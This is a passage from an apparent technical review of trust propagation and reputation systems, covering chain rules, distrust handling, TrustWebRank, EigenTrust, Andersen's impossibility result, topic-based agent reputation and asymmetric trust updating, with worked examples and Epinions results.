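Victor and colleagues describe two alternatives to multiplying the trust values. One takes the lowest value in the chain. The other, from fuzzy logic, adds the two values and subtracts 1, replacing any negative result with 0. For links of 0.5 and 0.7, the product is 0.35, the minimum is 0.5 and the fuzzy-logic rule gives 0.2. For Ada's chain of 0.8 and 0.9, the results are 0.72, 0.8 and 0.7. All three are higher than Cleo's 0.6, so Ada should trust Dan more than Cleo under any of these rules.

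Jamali objects to multiplying trust along a chain for two reasons. First, a chain of complete trust never weakens, since 1 × 1 × 1 is still 1. Jamali would therefore add a damping factor, λ, that reduces trust for each step after the first. With λ at 0.9, three links of complete trust would give 0.81. Second, Jamali thinks the link closest to the asker should count for more, but a product is the same in any order. This second objection has some merit, although the links differ more in kind than in weight. Multiplying gives the same low number in two different cases. If Ada has no faith in Ben's judgement, she learns nothing about Dan from Ben's opinion. If she has great faith in Ben and he thinks Dan is useless, she has learned something bad about Dan.

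Multiplying trust values causes a more serious problem at the middle of the scale. Suppose Ada is neutral about Ben, at 0.5, and Ben is neutral about Dan. Nobody in the chain has any evidence, so Ada should be neutral about Dan, but the product is 0.25. Under the choice rule of the 2008 model, with β = 1, a tip with trust 0.25 gets a weight of 0.58, against 1 for a tip from a neutral neighbour, so Ada would treat Dan as if he had a bad record. Long chains of good links have the same problem. Seven links of 0.9 give 0.48, so advice passed along such a chain counts for less than advice from a neighbour Ada knows nothing about.

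### A better rule for two-valued tastes

In the 2008 model, every agent either likes or dislikes each option, and trust between two agents reflects how often they agree. These assumptions are enough to calculate how much trust should pass along a chain of agents.

Let p be the share of options on which Ada and Ben agree, and q the share on which Ben and Dan agree. Ada and Dan agree about an option if both links agree. They also agree if both links disagree, because there are only two possible opinions. If Ada likes a box, Ben dislikes it and Dan disagrees with Ben, then Dan must like it. Assuming that agreement on one link is independent of agreement on the other, the probability that Ada and Dan agree is

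pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1 be the centred values of p and q. The formula then becomes (1 + xy)/2, which is xy on the centred scale. So multiplying is still right, but with centred trust instead of T.

The last column of this table drops the assumption of independence and shows the lowest and highest agreement that is logically possible.

| Trust on the two links | Product of T | Product of centred trust, converted back to T | Possible agreement between the ends |
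|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 to 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.80 to 1 |

The rules give nearly the same result for two good links. With centred trust, however, two neutral links give a neutral result, and trust over longer chains fades towards neutral instead of towards distrust. Six links of 0.9 give 0.63, and adding more such links never takes the result below 0.5.

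The usual rule multiplies the trust values T along a chain, which gives an impossible answer for two links of 0.1. If Ada and Ben agree on 10 options out of 100, and Ben and Dan also agree on 10, then Ada and Dan can differ on at most 20. They must therefore agree on at least 80, but the rule gives 1.

For the two neutral links, suppose a category has four options and each agent likes two. Ada likes the first and second, and Ben likes the first and third, so they agree on half. Dan also agrees with Ben on half, which leaves four possible profiles for him. One is identical to Ada's, one is the exact opposite, and two agree with hers on half. The average agreement is 0.5, which matches the formula, but Dan could be Ada's perfect adviser or her worst one, so she learns nothing from a neutral result.

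The new rule would also help with the incomplete search described earlier, where the like-minded expert Eva reached Ada only through Fay, who has the opposite tastes, and Ada usually followed the unsuitable expert, Gus. With the same trust on every link, multiplying centred trust gives Eva 0.905 and Gus 0.095, and at β = 1 Ada follows Eva about 90% of the time. Because Fay's tastes are opposite to Ada's, her low trust in Eva now counts in Eva's favour. Walter and colleagues did not simulate this rule, but this calculation suggests that part of the poor performance of incomplete search came from the formula rather than the search.

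This only makes sense when agents have opposed tastes. Suppose instead that they are judging which box keeps out grease. Ada gives Ben a trust score of 0.1 because he is careless, and Ben gives Dan 0.1. Ben is probably careless in judging Dan too, so his low score is weak evidence about Dan in either direction. It doesn't justify Ada giving Dan a score of 0.82, or one as low as 0.01.

The result also depends on the number of possible answers, k. If disagreements fall evenly across the other answers, the chance that two disagreements cancel out is divided by k − 1. With ten answers, two links of 0.1 give 0.01 + 0.81/9 = 0.10, the same as blind guessing. As k grows, the formula approaches the ordinary product, pq. The ordinary product therefore suits questions with many possible wrong answers, while the centred rule suits a choice between like and dislike.

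### Passing on distrust

Victor and colleagues describe three ways Ada might respond when she distrusts Ben and Ben distrusts Dan. She might trust Dan, reasoning that the enemy of her enemy is her friend. She might distrust Dan even more than she distrusts Ben, because even Ben distrusts him. Or she might ignore Ben's opinion and conclude nothing about Dan.

In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) call trusting an enemy's enemy multiplicative, because two negative numbers have a positive product, and call distrusting an enemy's enemy additive. They point out that multiplying can have a strange result: if Ada trusts Ben, Ben trusts Cleo and Cleo distrusts Ada, then Ada should distrust herself. Jøsang points out that if Ada thinks Ben is trying to trick her, she may want to believe the opposite of what he says, but Ben might expect that, and the reasoning then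 involves several levels of deception.

Ignoring Ben seems best when agents are unreliable. Victor and colleagues do this by keeping trust and distrust as separate numbers. Ada multiplies both of Ben's numbers for Dan by her trust in Ben, and her distrust of Ben has no effect. If Ada trusts Ben at 0.8 and he gives Dan 0.2 for trust and 0.6 for distrust, Ada gets 0.16 and 0.48. If she has no trust in Ben, she gets 0 and 0, which in this system represents ignorance about Dan. Jamali follows the same principle and counts reports of distrust only from neighbours that the asker trusts.

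### A test on real users

Guha and colleagues tested these ideas on the consumer-review site Epinions. The site paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, which led to a lot of cheating. It introduced its block list partly in response. The data covered 131,829 users and 841,372 links, of which about 85% expressed trust and the rest distrust.

The researchers hid one link at a time and tried to predict from the others whether it was trust or distrust, testing each of 81 methods on 3,250 links. Some methods ignored distrust. Others used "one-step distrust", in which trust can pass along any number of links but distrust only affects the last one, so nobody passes on the opinions of people they distrust. The rest treated trust as a positive number and distrust as a negative one, and multiplied them along the whole chain.

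The methods also differed in the routes they used to pass trust along. The direct route is Ada's chain. Another, called co-citation, starts from users who trust the same people. If Ada and Cleo both trust Ben, and Cleo also trusts Dan, then perhaps Ada should trust Dan. A combined version used both routes and gave a little weight to two others, including trusting people who trust you.

Always predicting trust would have been wrong about 15% of the time. The best method was wrong 6.4% of the time. Because trust links were so common, Guha and colleagues also scored the methods on a balanced set of 996 links, half trust and half distrust, where guessing would be wrong half the time. These are the error rates on that set for the family of methods that included the best one:

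| Treatment of distrust | Direct chains only | Co-citation only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 17.5% | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| One step | 16.2% | 15.9% | 14.7% |
| Multiplied all the way | 20.6% | 18.7% | 18.0% |

With 996 links, each figure is uncertain by about two percentage points, so the smaller gaps mean little. But on direct chains, multiplying distrust did worse than ignoring it, and one-step distrust did best throughout. In another family of methods, which added up chains of different lengths and discounted the longer ones, multiplying sometimes did best. The direct-chain result fits how Epinions members used distrust. They were mostly blocking bad reviewers, and someone a bad reviewer distrusts isn't necessarily a good reviewer.

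The rule for turning a continuous score into a yes or no mattered even more. The most successful rule took the people a user had already labelled, ranked them by score, inserted the unknown person, and copied the majority label of those nearby. For the best method, switching to this rule from a single site-wide cutoff reduced the balanced error from 25.3% to 14.7%. The scores are apparently better for ranking people than for measuring how far to trust any one of them.

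The study offers encouraging but limited support for transitive trust. Co-citation did about as well as direct chains, even though it doesn't depend on trust being transitive. Most of the hidden links joined people who were only two steps apart, so the results provide little evidence about long chains. The study also tested whether the method could predict whom a user would trust, not whether that trust would lead to better purchases.

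### Who takes the blame

Suppose Ada follows a tip from Dan that reached her through Ben, and she hates the boxes. In the 2008 model, she lowers her trust in Ben as if he had picked them himself. Ben's trust in Dan doesn't change, because Ben hasn't bought anything. He will keep passing Dan's tips to other people at 0.9 until he has a bad experience of his own.

It is reasonable for Dan's tips to affect Ada's score for Ben, since the score is supposed to cover all the advice she gets through him and Ben did vouch for Dan. But the score then mixes Ben's own tips with everybody else's. Suppose Ada and Ben agree about everything, and Ben and Dan agree on 80% of options. If Ada follows tips from Ben and Dan equally often, she likes 90% of what comes through Ben, and her trust in him settles near 0.9 (as long as gains and losses count equally). That is too low for Ben's own tips, which she always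 likes. Multiplying it by Ben's 0.8 trust in Dan gives 0.72 for Dan's tips, but she actually likes 80% of them. The product is too low because Dan's bad tips count twice, once in Ada's score for Ben and again in Ben's score for Dan.

Ada could do better by asking which link probably failed. Suppose she and Ben agree on 90% of options, and Ben and Dan on 60%. If only two opinions are possible, Ada and Dan disagree only when exactly one of those pairs disagrees. The chance that Ben agrees with Ada but not with Dan is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance that he agrees with Dan but not with Ada is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. So six times out of seven, Ben would have hated the boxes too, and Ada's confidence that he shares her opinion of them should fall only from 90% to about 86%.

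Agents could use a different rule without global knowledge, although Walter and colleagues defend theirs by saying that any other approach would require it. When Ben passes on a tip, he already sends his own trust in the source, or the product of the remaining links if the chain is longer. Ada could use that number to reduce the penalty for Ben without knowing anything else about the network.

Ada would still need a way to pass the rest of the blame to Dan. The obvious way is to tell Ben that the tip was bad and let him adjust his score. This works well for matters of fact, since a box that leaks grease for Ada will also leak for Ben. But in matters of taste, Ben should weigh Ada's complaint only as much as he shares her preferences, and he may have no score for her at all because links run one way.

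The simulations still produced good results despite this. Every agent shops at every step, so Ben soon tries Dan's advice for himself and corrects his score. The problem would be worse with a middleman agent that passes on recommendations but never buys anything. It would lose its clients' trust one by one without finding out which of its sources was at fault.

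## Combining many chains of trust: personal scores and shared reputations

So far, Ada has heard about Dan through a single chain, but most networks contain several. Ben and Cleo may both know Dan, or may both have heard about him from the same person. The links may also form a circle, with Ben trusting Dan, Dan trusting Cleo and Cleo trusting Ben. Ada needs one number, and the result depends heavily on how she calculates it. She can use only the best chain, treat every chain as separate evidence, or add up all possible routes. She can also use a reputation score that everybody shares instead of a personal one.

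### The best path

Suppose Ada's trust in Ben is 0.5. Ben completely trusts two people, Hal and Iris, and both of them completely trust Dan. Two paths lead from Ada to Dan, and both start with her link to Ben.

The simplest rule multiplies the trust values along each path and keeps the highest result, which is 0.5 here. This is correct if 0.5 is the probability that Ben's judgement is sound, because both paths fail when Ben is wrong.

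The rule does worse when the paths are separate. Suppose Ada trusts Ben and Cleo at 0.5 each, and each of them knows Dan and trusts him completely. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only a quarter of the time, so Ada's trust in Dan should be 0.75, but the best path gives 0.5. The rule also ignores negative reports. If Ada trusts both advisers at 0.8, and Ben gives Dan 0.9 while Cleo gives him 0.1, the result is 0.72, the same as it would be without Cleo's report.

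Some designers keep several paths but first remove the loops. They put Ada at the top, her neighbours on the next level and their neighbours below that, and delete every link that runs sideways or back up. Walter and colleagues object in their 2009 paper that this destroys the triangles of mutual acquaintances that are typical of social networks and may mark groups with high trust. Each agent also gets a different version of the network, so a central system needs a separate calculation for each agent. Removing loops doesn't solve the problem of shared links either, since both paths through Ben survive.

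### Paths as independent evidence

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, describe a system for AI agents that hire and pay one another across organisations. Agents publish signed statements about what other agents can do, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. To judge a stranger, an agent finds the paths that lead to it and combines them with this formula:

trust = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

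Each p is the strength of one path, calculated by multiplying together the path's confidence values and then multiplying by a path discount δ once for each link. The formula gives the probability that at least one path is sound, assuming paths fail independently. By default, δ is 0.5, paths have at most four links, and the system ignores paths weaker than 0.01.

In Ada's first network, without the discount, both paths have a strength of 0.5, so the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But both paths run through Ada's link to Ben, which limits the result to 0.5. The result is too high because the formula treats her single doubt about Ben as two independent doubts.

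Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge this problem and note that the error always makes trust too high. They calculate that it is at most 1/16 for a pair of two-link paths that share a link. This limit applies only to a single pair, and errors add up across many paths. Suppose Ada trusts Ben, Ben trusts ten friends and all ten trust Dan, with full confidence on every link. With δ at 0.5, each path has a strength of 0.125 and the formula gives 0.74. If each link really holds with probability 0.5, the correct figure is 0.47, and it could not exceed 0.5 however many friends Ben trusted. Larsen and Moghaddam leave measuring the error in real networks to future work.

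A second problem is that extra paths can only raise the score. When Ben gives Dan 0.9 and Cleo gives him 0.1, the formula without the discount gives 0.74, slightly more than the 0.72 from Ben alone. The increase makes sense if Cleo's 0.1 is weak evidence in Dan's favour, but not if it means that Dan has let her down nine times out of ten. Larsen and Moghaddam allow only positive statements so that agents can't smear their rivals, but this also prevents Cleo from warning anyone about Dan.

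An exact calculation would avoid the double counting by finding which combinations of working links leave at least one path intact. The number of combinations doubles with each added link, and no fast general method is known. Even listing the paths takes time. In tests on random networks, a typical NostrAgent query took 3 milliseconds with 100 agents and 2.4 seconds with 500.

### Adding up every route

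A different approach calculates Ada's trust in Dan from her neighbours' trust in him. The obvious way is to average their trust, weighted by how much she trusts each neighbour. Each neighbour's trust in Dan is calculated the same way from that neighbour's own neighbours, and so on.

This fails when the network has loops. Suppose every agent can reach every other, and Ada has the highest opinion of Dan. Her opinion is an average of her neighbours' opinions, so they must all think equally highly of him. The same applies to their neighbours, and so on through the network, so all agents have the same trust in Dan.

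Walter and colleagues avoid this in a method called TrustWebRank by adding each agent's direct trust and discounting what comes from further away. They first divide each agent's trust values by their total, so that they sum to 1. If S is the table of these normalised values, the table of indirect trust, T̃, satisfies

T̃ = S + δST̃

and the solution is

T̃ = (I − δS)⁻¹S = S + δS² + δ²S³ + …

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The first term is direct trust, the second covers all routes of two links, the third all routes of three links, and so on. These routes, called walks, can pass through the same agent more than once, so the method handles loops without deleting anything. With δ below 1, the sum always has a definite value. Walter and colleagues recommend a δ of about 0.75 to 0.85.

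In Ada's first network, normalising gives her only link, to Ben, a weight of 1. Ben's trust in Hal and Iris becomes 0.5 each, and their links to Dan stay at 1. The two three-link walks to Dan each have a product of 0.5, so at δ = 0.8 Dan's score is 0.64 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.64. Normalising prevents double counting because Ben has to divide his trust among his friends, so the score would still be 0.64 if he had ten friends who all trusted Dan.

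But normalising has removed Ada's doubt about Ben. Her only link would become 1 whether she trusted him at 0.5 or 0.1, so a sole neighbour counts as fully trusted. Walter and colleagues recognise that normalising loses this information, but they accept the loss to keep scores comparable.

| Ada's links | Best path | Independent paths | Exact probability | TrustWebRank, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
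| Ben at 0.5, two paths through him | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Ben and Cleo at 0.5, separate paths | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Ben at 0.1, two paths through him | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

TrustWebRank scores are relative, so they are useful for ranking Dan against other agents but don't give the probability that his advice is good.

Loops can still distort these scores. Suppose Ada trusts only Ben, Ben trusts only Dan, and Dan trusts nobody. Ben's score is 1 and Dan's is 0.8. Now suppose Dan and Hal start trusting only each other. Walks that reach Dan can go to Hal and back any number of times, so Dan's score rises to 0.8 + 0.8³ + 0.8⁵ + … = 2.22. Walter and colleagues divide the scores by the total score of Ada's neighbours to bring them back between 0 and 1, but that total is 1 here, so Dan stays at 2.22. He now ranks far above Ben, although Ada has learned nothing new about Dan's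 advice.

### Five reasonable requirements that conflict

Since all of these rules have flaws, it is natural to look for a better one. Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, approached the problem by listing properties that a good system should have and checking whether any system could have them all. In their model, some agents have voted for or against an item, and the system gives every other agent a positive, negative or neutral recommendation. All links are equally strong, but an agent can have several links to someone it trusts more. These are the five requirements, slightly simplified:

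1. Symmetry: the agents' names make no difference, and the system treats votes for and against alike.
2. Positive response: if Ada's recommendation is neutral and she gains a link to a new agent who voted for the item, her recommendation becomes positive.
3. Independence of irrelevant stuff: agents whom Ada can't reach have no effect on her recommendation, and neither do the links of agents who have voted, since they have already made up their minds.
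4. Neighbourhood consensus: if everyone Ben trusts votes for the item, and those voters have no other links, the system treats Ben as if he had voted for it too.
5. Transitivity: if Ada trusts group A more than group B, and B more than C, then she trusts A more than C.

The last requirement is about ranking groups, not whether trust passes along a chain. Ada trusts group A more than group B if she gets a positive recommendation when everyone in A votes for the item, everyone in B votes against it, and nobody else votes.

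Andersen and colleagues proved that no system can meet all five. Suppose Ada has one link to each of nine agents, four in group A, three in group B and two in group C. Each member of B also links to a further member of C, to whom no one else links. Two groups vote on opposite sides, and the third does not vote. A beats B by 4 to 3. B beats C by 3 to 2, because the members of B have voted and their links no longer matter. C beats A by 5 to 4, because the members of B have no votes of their own and each takes the view of the C member it links to. Ada therefore trusts A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A.

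Any four of the requirements can be met together, so a designer has to give up only one, and the fifth looks like the best one to drop. The members of B are witnesses in the first two votes and messengers in the third, and there is no good reason for Ada's ranking of the groups to stay the same when B's role changes.

Andersen and colleagues describe a system that meets the other four. It starts at Ada and follows links at random until it reaches someone who has voted. The recommendation is positive if this walk is more likely to end at a vote for the item than at a vote against it. This is the only system that meets the first four requirements and two more, trust propagation and scale invariance. Trust propagation allows shortcuts that replace two steps of the walk with one. Scale invariance means that multiplying all of an agent's links by the same number makes no difference.

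Scale invariance requires the same loss of information that normalising causes in TrustWebRank. A sole neighbour trusted at 0.1 counts as fully trusted. Anyone who thinks it shouldn't has to reject scale invariance, and then the proof no longer shows that the random walk is the only method that meets the remaining requirements.

The random walk does handle loops well. Suppose three friends have not tried an item. Each trusts the other two and one outsider, and all three outsiders vote against the item. If every agent follows the majority of the people it trusts, all three friends could get positive recommendations, because each would have two positive friends and one negative outsider. The random walk eventually leaves the circle and ends at a vote against. It also stops at the first voter, so an agent who has voted gains nothing by rearranging its own links, as Dan did with Hal. Andersen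 and colleagues point out that this kind of manipulation can succeed against personalised PageRank, a close relative of TrustWebRank.

### One score for everyone

TrustWebRank's formula prevents everyone from reaching the same opinion of Dan. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina instead use this convergence of opinions to produce a reputation. They had in mind file-sharing networks where some participants (peers) answered requests with fake or damaged files.

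Each peer scores another by subtracting its bad downloads from that peer from its good ones. It replaces negative scores with 0 and divides each score by the total. It then asks the peers it trusts about other peers, weighting each answer by its trust in the peer that gave it, and extends this to the peers they trust, and so on. With enough steps, every peer arrives at the same list of scores, in which a peer's reputation is the sum of the trust that others place in it, weighted by their own reputations.

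To make sure that the calculation settles, and to stop closed groups from trapping all the trust, Kamvar and colleagues give a few peers some trust in advance, such as the network's designers. If C is the table of normalised trust, Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns exchanged, p is the distribution of advance trust and a is its weight, the list of reputations t satisfies

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

As before, a drawback of normalising is that the scores are only relative. Normalising also gives a stranger the same score, 0, as a peer that has sent ten fake files.

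Longer routes of trust carry less information about taste. Suppose a population has two equal camps with opposite tastes, and each agent places 90% of its trust in its own camp. Over routes of two links, an agent's own camp gets 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the weight. Over ten links it gets 55%, and in the limit 50%, so agents choose advisers as if they knew nothing about taste. TrustWebRank with δ at 0.8 gives an agent's own camp 72%, because it gives nearby agents more weight. That is still less than the 90% in direct trust, so Ada loses some of what she knew about taste when she uses it to reach more distant agents.

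In file sharing, everyone wants working files, so replacing personal scores with a shared reputation does little harm. Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks with 63 good peers, three of them trusted in advance, and added malicious peers, up to 70% of the total. When the malicious peers did not conspire, EigenTrust kept bad downloads to about 10%, and most of those came from good peers that had shared bad files by mistake.

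A shared score can also lead everyone to choose the same source. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest peers that always downloaded from the source with the highest reputation. One peer kept gaining reputation and was on its way to handling nearly every request it could answer. A different peer became dominant in each run, so luck played a large part. When peers instead chose sources with probabilities proportional to their reputations, the busiest handled 8% of requests, and the system blocked bad files just as well. The researchers also reserved a 10% chance for sources with a reputation of 0, because newcomers could otherwise never build a reputation.

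### A test on Epinions

Walter and colleagues tested TrustWebRank on data they collected from Epinions in mid-2007. They began with 60,918 users, removed those who had written no reviews or had no trust links, and kept only the largest group whose members could all reach one another along trust links. This left 29,478 users, 731,220 reviews of 201,674 products, and 471,888 trust links. The average user had rated about 25 products.

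The researchers held back some of the ratings and tried to predict them from the rest. TrustWebRank weighted other people's ratings by the user's trust in them, and collaborative filtering weighted them by how similar those people's past ratings were to the user's. A third method averaged everyone's ratings of the product.

In a separate comparison, they looked at which products people review. For each user and method, they listed the 100 products reviewed most often by the people the method selected, then measured how much the list overlapped with the products the user had reviewed. The impersonal version used the 100 most-reviewed products on the whole site.

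| Measure | TrustWebRank | Collaborative filtering | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings it could predict | 75.1% | 41.7% | not given |
| Average error, on a scale from 0 to 1 | about 0.22 | about 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Overlap with the products a user reviewed | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

TrustWebRank's clearest advantage was coverage. Collaborative filtering relies on people who have rated some of the same products as the user, and they are often hard to find when people have rated 25 products each out of 200,000. Trust links can lead to people who have rated none of the same products. But Walter and colleagues had removed poorly connected users, so coverage would probably be lower for a typical member.

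The plain average had a lower error than both personal methods. About 75% of the ratings were four or five stars, so users seldom disagreed about a product, which left few differences in taste for a personal method to use. The plain average also used every available rating, which reduces the effect of odd ones. Walter and colleagues note that the average does worse than collaborative filtering on data with more varied ratings, such as MovieLens film ratings. The Epinions result is therefore weak evidence against personal trust in general, but it does show that a personal method is not worth the extra effort when everybody gives much the same rating.

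Massa and Avesani's *Trust-aware Recommender Systems* earlier reported that systems using trust were the most accurate on Epinions data. But Walter and colleagues say a plain average also did well in that test.

The overlap results favour personal methods more. TrustWebRank scored about twice as high as the site-wide list, so Epinions members seem to have differed more in what they reviewed than in how many stars they gave. Collaborative filtering scored higher still, but it had a built-in advantage because it selects people who have reviewed some of the same products. A better test would have people follow the recommendations and report whether they were satisfied, which is how agents learn in the 2008 model.

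### When a shared score is enough

A shared reputation works well for matters of fact, because pooling everyone's experiences gives a more reliable score than any one agent could produce. It also helps newcomers, who have no neighbours to ask, and it takes much less storage. A million agents need only a million shared scores, while a full table of personal scores would have a trillion entries. Walter and colleagues reduce that number by calculating each agent's scores for only a limited number of others, since trust in distant agents is small.

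When agents have different needs, a shared score will be wrong for some of them, however much data it uses. Massa and Avesani found in *Controversial Users Demand Local Trust Metrics* that a significant portion of Epinions members were controversial, meaning that many people trusted them and many others distrusted them. Any single score for such a member will be wrong for a large group of users.

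Personal scores can produce echo chambers, where people hear only from those who already agree with them. *Trust Metrics on Controversial Users* (Massa and Avesani, 2007) contrasts this extreme with the tyranny of the majority that shared scores can produce.

A designer can often tell from the records which kind of score a population needs. If disagreements about a supplier fade as people deal with it more, they were mostly due to chance, and pooling is safe. If they persist, the supplier probably serves some customers better than others. Suppose a firm has satisfied one bakery in 18 of 20 orders and another in 4 of 20. A shared score of 55% would mislead both bakeries, because if that were the firm's true success rate for each, the first would see a record as good as 18 of 20 less than once in a thousand times.

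Agents can also combine the two kinds of score. Kamvar and colleagues suggest a weighted average of a peer's reputation and the user's own trust in that peer, so that users can avoid a peer that treats them badly but serves everyone else well. A user could sensibly start with most of the weight on reputation and shift it towards personal trust as they gain experience.

### Scores that vary by topic

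A single reputation score also can't show that an agent is good at, for example, medicine but not coding. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) replaces the score with a list of numbers, or vector, whose direction represents what the agent is good at and whose length represents how much reputation it has built up.

TrustFlow passes reputation from one agent to another when they work together, but only for the topic of that work. It uses a language model to turn the text of each exchange into a vector, then compares this with the sender's reputation, which is also a vector. In a simplified example with two topics, suppose an agent has a reputation of 3 in medicine and 1 in coding. In one version of the method, if this agent hires another for a medical task, it passes on up to 3 in medicine and nothing in coding. If it hires another for coding, it passes on at most 1 in coding and nothing in medicine.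 A system with a single score would treat the two cases alike, so the agent's reputation in medicine would also raise the score of a programmer it hired.

Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 simulated agents in eight fields, such as medicine, law and coding. For each of ten queries, TrustFlow picked the top five agents, and the score was the share of them whose main field matched the query. The network had 70 exchanges with known content and 612 with unknown content, for which TrustFlow estimated the topic as halfway between the two agents' specialities. The best version scored 78%. With 156 known exchanges and no unknown ones, another version scored 88%, or 98% if an agent's second field also counted. Seliuchenko concludes that more data matters more than the choice of formula.

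These results are preliminary. With ten queries and five places each, a difference of four percentage points is just two agents in 50 places. The tests also measure whether TrustFlow finds agents in the right field, not whether those agents do good work. The calculation starts from each agent's own public content, which already reveals its field. Seliuchenko also compares versions of TrustFlow only with one another, not with a single-score system, so it is unclear how much the spread of reputation contributes to the results.

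TrustFlow's scores are still shared, since two users who send the same query get the same ranking. Shared scores are enough if Ada wants a packaging expert and Ben wants a baker, because the topics differ. If both want attractive boxes, but one likes plain card and the other likes gold lettering, the topic is the same and only a personal score can reflect their different tastes.

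## Slow gains and fast losses: asymmetric trust updating

Every way of combining chains starts from direct trust scores, so errors in those scores carry over into indirect trust and reputation. Agents build the scores from experience, and many designers make a score fall much further after a bad result than it rises after a good one. This asymmetry makes decent advisers look worse than they are.

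### The update rule

Walter and colleagues state their rule in centred trust, x, where 0 is neutral. After each purchase, an agent updates its score for the neighbour who passed on the tip:

- after a good result, x becomes γx + (1 − γ)
- after a bad result, x becomes (1 − γ)x − γ

The asymmetry parameter, γ, lies between 0 and 1. The rule is easier to read on the ordinary scale from 0 to 1. A good result multiplies the gap between T and full trust by γ, and a bad result multiplies T by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.5, a good result halves the gap and a bad one halves the trust. Above 0.5, trust falls faster than it rises. For Cleo, whom Ada trusts at 0.6, the rule gives these values:

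| γ | T after a good tip | T after a bad tip | Good tips needed to return to 0.6 after a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 4 |

At γ = 0.8, one failure lowers a fully trusted adviser's trust score from 1 to 0.2, and the adviser then needs ten successes in a row to pass 0.9 again. A newcomer starts at 0.5 and needs only eight, so an adviser who has just given one bad tip after a hundred good ones is trusted less than a newcomer.

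The rule has only one parameter, so it can't make trust change slowly in both directions. Gains close a share 1 − γ of the gap and losses remove a share γ of the trust. These shares add up to 1, so at least one is always a half or more. *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) sets the two rates separately, at about 0.10 for gains and 0.30 for losses, in a model of organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time. With those rates, the rule above would lower trust in an adviser from 1 to 0.7 after a failure, which seems more sensible for an adviser with a long record. The model also keeps a separate record of past violations, which limits how far trust can recover.

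### Where trust settles

Suppose Ada keeps consulting an adviser who is right with probability p, however little she trusts that adviser. The following derivation is this reference's own. With probability p, T rises by (1 − γ)(1 − T), and with probability 1 − p it falls by γT. On average, T stops moving when the two balance:

p(1 − γ)(1 − T) = (1 − p)γT

In centred trust, the solution is

x = (p − γ) / (p + γ − 2pγ)

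The odds form of Ada's settled trust, T/(1 − T), equals the adviser's odds of being right, p/(1 − p), divided by γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.8 the divisor is 4, as if Ada counted every failure four times. An adviser who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 4 gives 2.25 to 1, so T settles near 0.69.

| Share of tips that are good | Settled T at γ = 0.2 | Settled T at γ = 0.5 | Settled T at γ = 0.8 |
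|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0.8, anyone who is right less than 80% of the time ends up below neutral.

Walter and colleagues instead claim that trust between two agents settles at their similarity, ω, which measures the agreement between their profiles on a scale from −1 to 1. If Ada and an adviser agree on a share p of options, ω is 2p − 1. The formula gives this value only when γ is 0.5, or when the adviser is always right or always wrong. For example, if two agents agree on half of all options, their similarity is 0, but at γ = 0.8 centred trust settles at −0.6.

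Their mistake is to replace each result with its long-run average in both lines of the rule, which leads them to find that each line settles at ω. But the first line applies only after good results and the second only after bad ones. This makes no difference in a population with two opposite profiles, because a neighbour's own tips are always good or always bad. It does matter with the six profiles described earlier, where each agent agrees with four of the other five profiles on half of the options.

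The distortion is harmless in some comparisons. If Ada's scores for several neighbours have settled, γ divides all their odds by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. The 2008 choice rule depends only on the ratios between those odds, so the distortion cancels out there too.

Settled scores cause problems when Ada compares them with something else, such as a stranger's starting score of 0.5. An adviser who is right 70% of the time settles at 0.37 and so ranks below the stranger. Chains of trust are also affected. If Ada and Ben agree on 90% of options, and so do Ben and Dan, each link settles at 0.69 when γ is 0.8. Multiplying the two gives 0.48, so Ada is slightly suspicious of Dan, although they would agree about 82% of the time.

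The scores also swing widely around their averages. At γ = 0.8, any failure leaves T at 0.2 or less, and it usually takes three successes to bring it back above 0.5. An adviser who is right 90% of the time is therefore below neutral about 27% of the time, compared with 10% at γ = 0.5.

### Why fast losses helped in the simulations

Walter and colleagues simulated γ at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with 10 and with 50 categories. In both cases, populations with a higher γ approached the best performance sooner. This is puzzling at first, because replacing γ with 1 − γ only swaps the speeds at which agents learn from good and bad results. At γ = 0.2, agents learn from good results as quickly as they learn from bad ones at γ = 0.8.

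A likely explanation is that trusting a bad adviser does more harm than distrusting a good one. Early in a run, a neighbour with opposite tastes sometimes passes on a good tip from somebody else. At γ = 0.2, this tip raises T from 0.5 to 0.9, and it then takes three bad tips to bring T below neutral. At γ = 0.8, the good tip raises T only to 0.6, and a single bad tip then cuts it to 0.12.

A like-minded neighbour may also pass on a bad tip. At γ = 0.8, Ada's trust in that neighbour then falls to 0.1 and takes three good tips to recover. Meanwhile she can take good advice from somebody else, so losing this trust harms her less than trusting a bad neighbour, who leads her into bad purchases.

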